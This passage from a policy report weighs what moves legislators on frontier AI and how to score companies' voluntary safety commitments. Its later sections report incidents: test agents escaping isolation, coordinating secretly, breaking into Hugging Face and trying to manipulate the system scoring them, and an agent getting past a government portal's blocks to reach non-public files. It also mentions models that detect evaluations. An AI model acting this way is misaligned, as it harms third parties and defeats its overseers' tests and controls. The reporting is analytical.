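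The EU's law nevertheless goes further than the American ones. CSIS notes that it covers more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. This may be partly because the EU was already negotiating an AI bill when ChatGPT appeared. Supporters of new duties only had to amend that bill, whereas a legislature starting from nothing needs a majority for having a law at all.

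South Korea's National Assembly passed its framework law on AI on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Members merged 19 bills, and earlier versions had been before the assembly since 2020. Its stated purposes include protecting people's rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness. Most of the law concerns support for industry, such as data centres and training, but it also requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is too small to matter much to a frontier developer. The government presented the law as the world's second comprehensive AI statute, after the EU's. The law's passage is weak evidence about what danger justifies regulation, because a country can pass such a law mainly to promote its AI industry.

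### The US Congress on 29 September 2026

The US failure is the most informative because so many of the supposed triggers for binding law were present at once. After Mythos appeared in April 2026, the Trump administration responded by considering mandatory checks on models before release, according to CSIS, but its June executive order set up only a voluntary process. That same month, it used existing export-control powers to bar people without US citizenship from access to Mythos and a related model. Evidence about a capability therefore did lead to a binding measure within weeks, but only where the executive already had the power to impose one.

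The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by mid-September the heads of several AI companies were themselves asking for regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published on 22 September, three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms had not done enough to prevent serious damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

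On Tuesday 29 September, while company leaders were at the White House for the voluntary Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Unanimous consent involves no recorded vote, and a single objection stops a bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

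The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. These terms come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

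Warner had hardened his position over the summer. His Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July without co-sponsors, combined testing before release with voluntary incident reports, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The bill defined a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have addressed Newsom's objection to using computing power as a proxy for risk.

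On the Senate floor, Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards should deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties. But he said he shared the concern about the danger and was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

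This was a change for Cruz. At an earlier hearing he had treated even testing regimes as unnecessary at best and called official guidance "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Evidence of risk may well have helped persuade him that some law was needed, but it could not settle who should enforce the law or whether it should override the states, the points on which he opposed Warner. More alarming test results would probably not have removed his objection. Evidence on how a similar board had performed elsewhere might have helped with the question of enforcement, but the question of state powers is largely one of political principle.

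Cruz's own bill had stalled too. Senate negotiators had discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On the morning of the 29th, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both considered the talks at a standstill. An older bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have required the Energy Department to test advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the committee that Cruz chairs, exactly a year before he blocked Warner.

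One senator refused to let Warner's bill skip the normal process, and nobody knows how the other 99 would have voted, so the episode does not show that the Senate rejected mandatory safety reviews. The complaint about haste had some merit, since the bill had no number and no committee had examined it. But the normal process was not producing anything either. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, told reporters that if a "catastrophic event" involving AI occurred before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. That was an explicit trigger for action, but a law meant to prevent such an event would come too late if the Senate waited for one.

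Democrats won control of Congress in November and plan a series of AI bills starting in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). If one passes and the evidence has changed little since September, the election will explain its passage better than any incident. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

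### Sorting the possible causes

Each of the usual explanations for AI legislation fits at least one success or failure badly.

| Possible cause | Before frontier AI laws that passed | Before frontier AI bills that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | None cited in SB 53 or in the EU's preamble | The attack on Hugging Face came two months before Cruz's objection |
| An expert report | The California report came three months before SB 53 | A House task force had reported in December 2024, and Congress did not act |
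| Another jurisdiction's law | New York and Illinois followed California, and South Korea followed the EU | Warner's bill followed three state laws and the EU's |
| Company support | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 | Chief executives called for regulation two weeks before Cruz's objection |
| Public opinion | In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if development slowed | Polls commissioned by supporters of SB 1047 found majorities for it, and most Americans were dissatisfied with AI firms in September 2026 |

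Public opinion explains the least. It favoured regulation throughout and hardly varied, so it cannot account for why one bill passed and another failed, although public support may be necessary for any bill to pass.

Laws in other jurisdictions made it easier to pass one in New York, because Hochul could copy most of a text that companies had already accepted. But in Congress, state laws gave Cruz another reason to hold out for a bill that would replace them.

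Company support seems important in the states, but support for a particular bill is more informative than a call for regulation in general, which carries little risk for a chief executive. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes that companies can propose sweeping policies they know are unlikely to go anywhere and still claim to have warned the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023 and two years later called government approval before release "disastrous", according to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* by the blogger thezvi. SB 53 had the support of one major developer, Anthropic, but it is unclear whether that support helped the bill pass or whether legislators softened the bill until a company could endorse it.

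There are too few cases for any method to separate these causes. Five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and there are fewer than ten frontier AI laws and prominent failures to compare. The cases are also not independent, since Wiener wrote both Californian bills, New York copied much of the second, and the same companies lobbied everywhere. Looking mainly at places that passed laws leaves out the many legislatures that had the same reports and news stories and did nothing. A pattern in what moved politicians also would not show what ought to move them, because a legislature can act on poor evidence and turn out to be right.

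### Whether visible harm moves legislators faster

A common view is that lawmakers respond much faster to identifiable victims than to tests of what a model could do. Laws on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) and companion chatbots (which simulate a friend or partner) provide a rough way to check this.

The record in Congress offers some support for this. In October 2023 a classmate made and circulated fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. Her senator, Ted Cruz, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The act makes it a crime to publish nude images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, 19 months after the incident. In September 2026 Cruz called it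 the only major AI-related bill to have become law in that Congress, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Congress has passed no law based on evidence of frontier capabilities.

In late August 2024, reports of Telegram groups sharing sexual deepfakes of students and other women caused a national outcry in South Korea. The National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such material about a month later, on 26 September. By contrast, it passed the framework AI law in December, after more than four years of discussion.

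But other bills with obvious victims have made slow progress. A bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them passed the Senate in January 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it at that stage in August. An earlier version passed the Senate in 2024 but died in the House. The NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own voice and likeness, had hearings and cleared the Judiciary Committee. Cruz feared it would restrict satire and other protected speech, and he blocked it on 30 September 2026, the day after he blocked Warner's bill by the same means. Republicans remain divided over whether to hold platforms liable for harm to children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

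Two California bills complicate the claim further, because they were supported by quite different kinds of evidence but went through the same legislative session and took about the same time. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and his mother later campaigned for legislation. SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. When he announced it, Newsom spoke of young people harmed by technology. His office's announcement of SB 53 two weeks earlier had relied on the expert report.

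Counting from the first event makes little difference. SB 243 came 20 months after Setzer's death, and SB 53 came 20 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the claim, because experts were warning about catastrophic risk well before Wiener introduced any bill on it. The result depends heavily on the starting date, and capability evidence has no natural one.

Bills about visible harm also tend to require less, which is a confounding factor. Few people defend publishing fake nude images of a schoolgirl, and banning this costs a model developer almost nothing. Large technology companies supported the Take It Down Act. A mandatory review before release could delay a product worth billions, so it would meet more resistance regardless of the evidence for it.

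Newsom's decisions help separate the effect of a harm's visibility from that of a bill's burden on companies. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. He wrote that it might amount to a total ban for minors. Both bills drew on the same kind of tragedy. He also vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the lighter SB 53, though both drew on the same kind of forecast. Across these four decisions, the burden on companies predicts the result, but the visibility of the harm does not. But these are one governor's decisions in a state that depends heavily on the technology industry, and Illinois has since enacted the audits that California dropped.

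## Measuring whether companies keep their commitments

Under one of the conditions Britain set in 2024, ministers would consider a law if they were not confident that "all relevant parties" would implement voluntary measures effectively. They have never published a method for judging this. Researchers have worked out most of such a method, but much of the information it requires is available only to the companies.

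### From a promise to a checklist

A scorer starts by breaking each promise into items that two people working separately would mark the same way. This is difficult when promises are vague. In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies agreed to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Advancing privacy, for instance, has no clear point of completion. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned that sentence into four yes-or-no questions and wrote their own test for each. A company passed on trust and safety teams if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Because the White House had not written that test, a company that failed it could fairly reply that it had promised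 something else.

The scorer must also decide what counts as proof. A company's statement that it restricts access to its models is weak evidence, much weaker than a report from an auditor who tried to get in. Test results can also serve as proof, but Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure stops working as a check once a system can detect an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. In that case, a company could mislead readers even if it published every result honestly.

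Finally, the scorer should record "no evidence" separately from "no". Most scorecards give both a zero, so a company that keeps quiet about excellent security gets the same score as a company with none. A legislator needs to tell the two apart, because silence is a reason to require disclosure rather than better security.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items, for a total of 480 judgements. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. They attribute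 much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team settled the judgements on which the two disagreed.

The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months earlier. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

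| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

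The highest score, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is somewhat inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got most of their marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, which is still the highest figure for any commitment. Other marks were easy to earn and are weak evidence that the promises had any effect. Every company earned the mark for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway for marketing. Every company also earned the mark for joining a forum for sharing information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

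Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list in the text among eleven companies with a score of zero but give full marks in their tables.

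A company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret, so a low score on protecting model weights is hard to interpret. The low score on rewarding outsiders who find flaws is more worrying, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and most of them probably had no such scheme for their AI systems.

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The average score of 53.3% therefore measures what companies had publicly shown they did by the end of 2024, and they may have done more. But the scoring was also generous in places, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for instance, received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although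 the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done on each item and what they changed because of the commitment.

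### Newer scorecards and the Seoul promises

The best-known recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed. The top three scores on the index's four-point scale were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

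These grades are only loosely related to compliance. The panel judged companies against its own view of good practice, so a company that promised little could keep its word and still fail. The grades also depend on how much companies choose to tell the panel. Fortune (2025) reported that reviewers for the December 2025 edition used public material and survey answers from only five of the eight companies. The institute also wants the index to put pressure on companies, which is a reason to check its evidence before relying on its grades.

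Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. According to the researcher who led the evidence-gathering, Anthropic would now consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same, OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned their pledges entirely. All four had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a similar promise.

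The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists six signatories that launched or updated a framework around the summit: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic and OpenAI already had one. At least eight of the original sixteen signatories had therefore published a framework by the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft.

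It is much harder to check whether a company would hold back a dangerous model, because that promise produces no evidence until the company has one and must choose what to do with it.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose five developers make the same promises and score 95, 90, 90, 85 and 20 out of 100, and ministers want at least 80 from every relevant party. Whether the voluntary measures have failed depends on what the fifth developer does. If it makes only small models that sort customers' emails, ministers can leave it out, and the other four pass. If it builds frontier models, the measures have failed, because a dangerous model from one careless company does the same damage however careful the others are. Even if the other four all improved to 100, raising the average from 76 to 84, the danger from the fifth would remain.

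An average can also hide a failure within a single company. A developer that passes 19 items out of 20 scores 95%, but the item it fails might be the security of its model weights. Ministers could name a few essential items that every relevant company must pass, whatever its total score.

This approach changes which of the White House scores matter. Apple's 13.3% lowers the average but matters little, because Apple does not build frontier models. The lowest score among members of the Frontier Model Forum was 66.7%. A more serious problem is that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral never signed the commitments and so have no scores. A minister who looked only at signatories would miss all three companies that the Future of Life Institute's panel gave failing grades.

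### Four ways to fall short

A company may fail to do what it promised, do it late, rewrite the promise, or leave outsiders unable to tell whether it kept the promise, and a single score hides these differences.

Outsiders can establish that a company has not done something mainly when the company promised to do it publicly. Apple, for example, met only one of the seven items on public reporting. Because that commitment was a promise to publish, the missing documents are evidence of a breach, though Apple could argue that it had released no model the commitment covered.

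Scorers should record how late a company is in keeping a commitment and whether it released any models in the meantime. Even a delay of a few months can be long enough for a developer to release a more capable model without the promised rules. In February 2025, xAI said it would revise its draft framework within three months. It published the final version that August, after releasing a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July.

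Outsiders cannot verify many of the remaining promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and for the ability to copy themselves, but it has not published the results. It may have kept its promise, but an outsider cannot tell and should record the item as unknown rather than as a pass or a fail.

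If a company rewrites a commitment to match its conduct, a scorer who checks only the current text will find that it complies. The scorer therefore needs to keep the original text and mark the company against both versions. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing its old frameworks, usually with the changes marked. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a major revision in February and four more versions by 8 July.

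### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and implied in it that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It also turned some of the stronger safeguards, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

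Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

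Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the revision a broken commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that a footnote in an earlier version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The commitment to pause had therefore always been conditional, although Anthropic let people believe otherwise. They also relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could do the company serious harm. On balance, they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not follow.

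This defence is partly reasonable. A company should change its tests if it finds that they do not measure what it intended, and a law that fixed the 2023 thresholds might have preserved a mistake. But ambiguous thresholds do not explain why Anthropic should stop promising to pause. That change depends on the argument that a company that pauses alone will fall behind less careful rivals. If this argument is correct, it is a reason to doubt that any company will keep a commercially damaging promise that its competitors are free to ignore. Ministers applying the British condition could therefore fully accept Anthropic's explanation and still lose confidence in voluntary measures.

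To compensate for the changes, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the first report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. METR thought Anthropic had relied too much on a survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work. The new reports gave outsiders more to examine, but Anthropic's reasoning in them was not always sound.

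### What outside access changed

The second report, of August 2026, let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. This figure matters because the February framework set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year.

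METR's reviewers saw a private version of the report and other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

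The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so a scorer who only checked whether it was true would have passed it. But it left out how close the company was to the threshold and how unsure it was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access to the private data therefore changed the assessment of whether a safeguard should have been triggered, but not of the overall danger.

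Other outsiders still cannot check METR's work properly. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but it means the public has to trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic. Outside review also depends on the company agreeing to it, and a company with more to hide can refuse.

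Sometimes a company does not know that it has fallen short. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. No public scorecard could have caught this at the time. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, and a scorer who only counted known lapses would punish it for being more open than its rivals.

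### Why compliance may depend on a threat of law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), by Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, models why a company would accept a costly promise that nobody can enforce. In the model, a regulator offers a polluter a deal while a legislature might pass a law instead. A company that cares only about cost will agree to spend up to the cost of obeying the law multiplied by the probability that the law passes if there is no deal. If the law would cost it $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the company will agree to spend up to $30 million, but only up to $5 million if the chance falls to 5%.

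How much of that sum the public gets depends on bargaining power. A strong regulator can push the company close to its limit, but a weak one may accept much less because it too prefers a modest deal to gambling on a law that might never pass. The model predicts that promises will weaken as the threat of a law recedes, though not that every promise will collapse without it, because companies also have other reasons to behave well, such as their reputation and the fear of an accident.

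American events fit this prediction. Federal regulation seemed a real possibility when the White House commitments began in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Companies weakened their pause pledges over the same period, but competition also grew fiercer and several states passed laws, so the timing cannot prove that losing the threat of federal regulation caused the change. A minister should at least be wary of good scores from a period when companies expected regulation, since companies may behave differently once they stop expecting it.

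The threat can also come from a penalty attached to the promise itself. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of developers. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers learn to take precautions without any rules. If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, they all do better by taking the risk. In between, they would be better off if everyone took precautions, but each is tempted to skip them. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this middle range runs from about 33% to 78%.

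Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be safe. Developers who broke their promise faced punishment, but those who refused to promise did not. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to promise, keep the promise if the other side had also made one, and punish developers who broke theirs. When punishment was inefficient, some developers broke their promises. Anthropic's revised framework resembles half of the successful strategy, because its stronger safeguards depend on what competitors do, but nobody punishes a competitor that cheats.

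The model has a serious limitation as a guide to policy because a disaster in it harms only the developer that took the risk, whereas the disasters that worry governments would mostly hurt other people. If the model included those losses, it would favour risk-taking in fewer cases, and the argument for letting developers opt out of safety promises would be weaker.

Voluntary schemes in other industries have a mostly discouraging record. Donal McCarthy and Paul Morling's *Using Regulation as a Last Resort* (2015) assessed 161 schemes and found that over 80% performed poorly on at least one measure, such as the ambition of their targets or the share of companies that joined. A scheme can do badly on one measure and still be useful, and the study was done for the RSPB, a British conservation charity that favours stronger environmental rules. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides's *Assessing the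 Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008) combined earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms and found that participants had improved no more than non-participants. Programmes in which firms monitored themselves did worst. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied largely on self-monitoring for years, and most frontier AI commitments still do.

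## Weighing evidence of danger: capabilities, near misses and harm

To judge whether voluntary commitments are still adequate to the danger, a minister needs evidence about the danger itself, because compliance evidence only shows whether companies are keeping their commitments. Evidence of danger can come from tests of what models can do, near misses or actual harm. Capability tests provide the earliest evidence, but it is also the easiest to dispute. Actual harm is hard to dispute, but a law passed after it happens can only prevent later cases.

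### What each grade can establish

In a capability test, researchers give a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how often it succeeds. They can do this before release, in time to act on the results. A good test shows that a model can do the task under stated conditions. For harm to occur, someone, or the model itself, has to attempt the task in the real world, and the target's defences have to fail. Tests on a simulated network that nobody is guarding therefore tend to exaggerate the danger. Tests can also understate it if a model detects that it is being tested.

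A near miss is evidence that several steps towards serious harm have happened together without anyone staging them. Investigators can see which safeguard failed and what the model did next, but not how likely the remaining steps were, and these may include the hardest one. The public hears only about near misses that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

Actual harm persuades people best, but it can be hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. One reason is that fraud victims rarely learn whether AI wrote the email they received. A single vivid case can also mislead, since it may be far worse than the typical one.

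### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software first. The project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

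The fullest public review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic's announcement had praised together. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal based on results from an earlier version of Mythos, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

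The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, offers a partial check because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

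Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed the entire attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The technology journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

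Supporters of legislation can point to what might have happened if a less careful developer had reached the capability first. Epoch AI thinks wide access to it would probably force organisations to patch their software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Opponents can reply that defenders got their head start without a law requiring it.

Opponents can also question the capability itself. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complains that outsiders cannot evaluate the model and that the human role in its successes is unclear. AISI's tests largely answer this complaint, at least for exploitation. The doubt about well-defended targets is more serious. Mythos is therefore good evidence of a dangerous capability, but it does little to show that voluntary measures had failed to contain it.

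### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face involved a failure of containment. OpenAI was running an internal safety test with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and had tried to isolate them from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face in an effort to do well on the test. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

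Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, told Axios that after the agents had found the answers, they kept coordinating and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security footage to swap it. She thinks developers who only secure their test environments are fighting a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months.

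This incident is the best single argument from 2026 for legislation. It combined a dangerous ability, a tendency to use it without permission and a failed safeguard, at one of the world's best-resourced developers. OpenAI's teams had also noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The incident suggests plausible versions of the details that Britain's 2024 condition about mitigations left out.

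The first argument against binding law is that the agents were trying to score well on a test, not to hurt anyone. Voluntary openness also worked fairly well afterwards. OpenAI published a technical report and gave outsiders access, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation.

The investigation also concentrated on one week in July. Its three investigators could not read everything in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe it deceived them but cannot confirm this. Their account of how the attacking agents reasoned therefore deserves less confidence than the fact that the break-in happened.

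### The Australian portal

In September, the Australian government announced another intrusion, which had happened on 18 June. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), an OpenAI research team used an agent to look up public spending on medicines. After a government portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked it, the agent tried other routes, gained access to non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

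*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August, while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity". The company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox.

This incident is in one respect more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent was doing ordinary research rather than taking a test, which is closer to everyday use. OpenAI took weeks to notice it, and the Australian authorities apparently did not notice until OpenAI wrote to them.

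But the damage was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. A public statistics site is presumably easier to enter than a tax or defence system. Existing law may already cover the breach, since the government has asked for advice on whether anyone committed an offence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident would inform his government's AI standards legislation, but he was already planning that legislation before the breach.

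*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the summer's incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems, have damaged the public trust Britain needs if people are to adopt AI. A harmless intrusion can damage trust almost as much as a harmful one, so this argument holds despite Marles's reassurance. But it supports measures that would reassure people, which may not be the ones that reduce the danger most. The committee also found that Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk, so it has no threshold for judging an incident like the Australian one.

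### The PHP flaws

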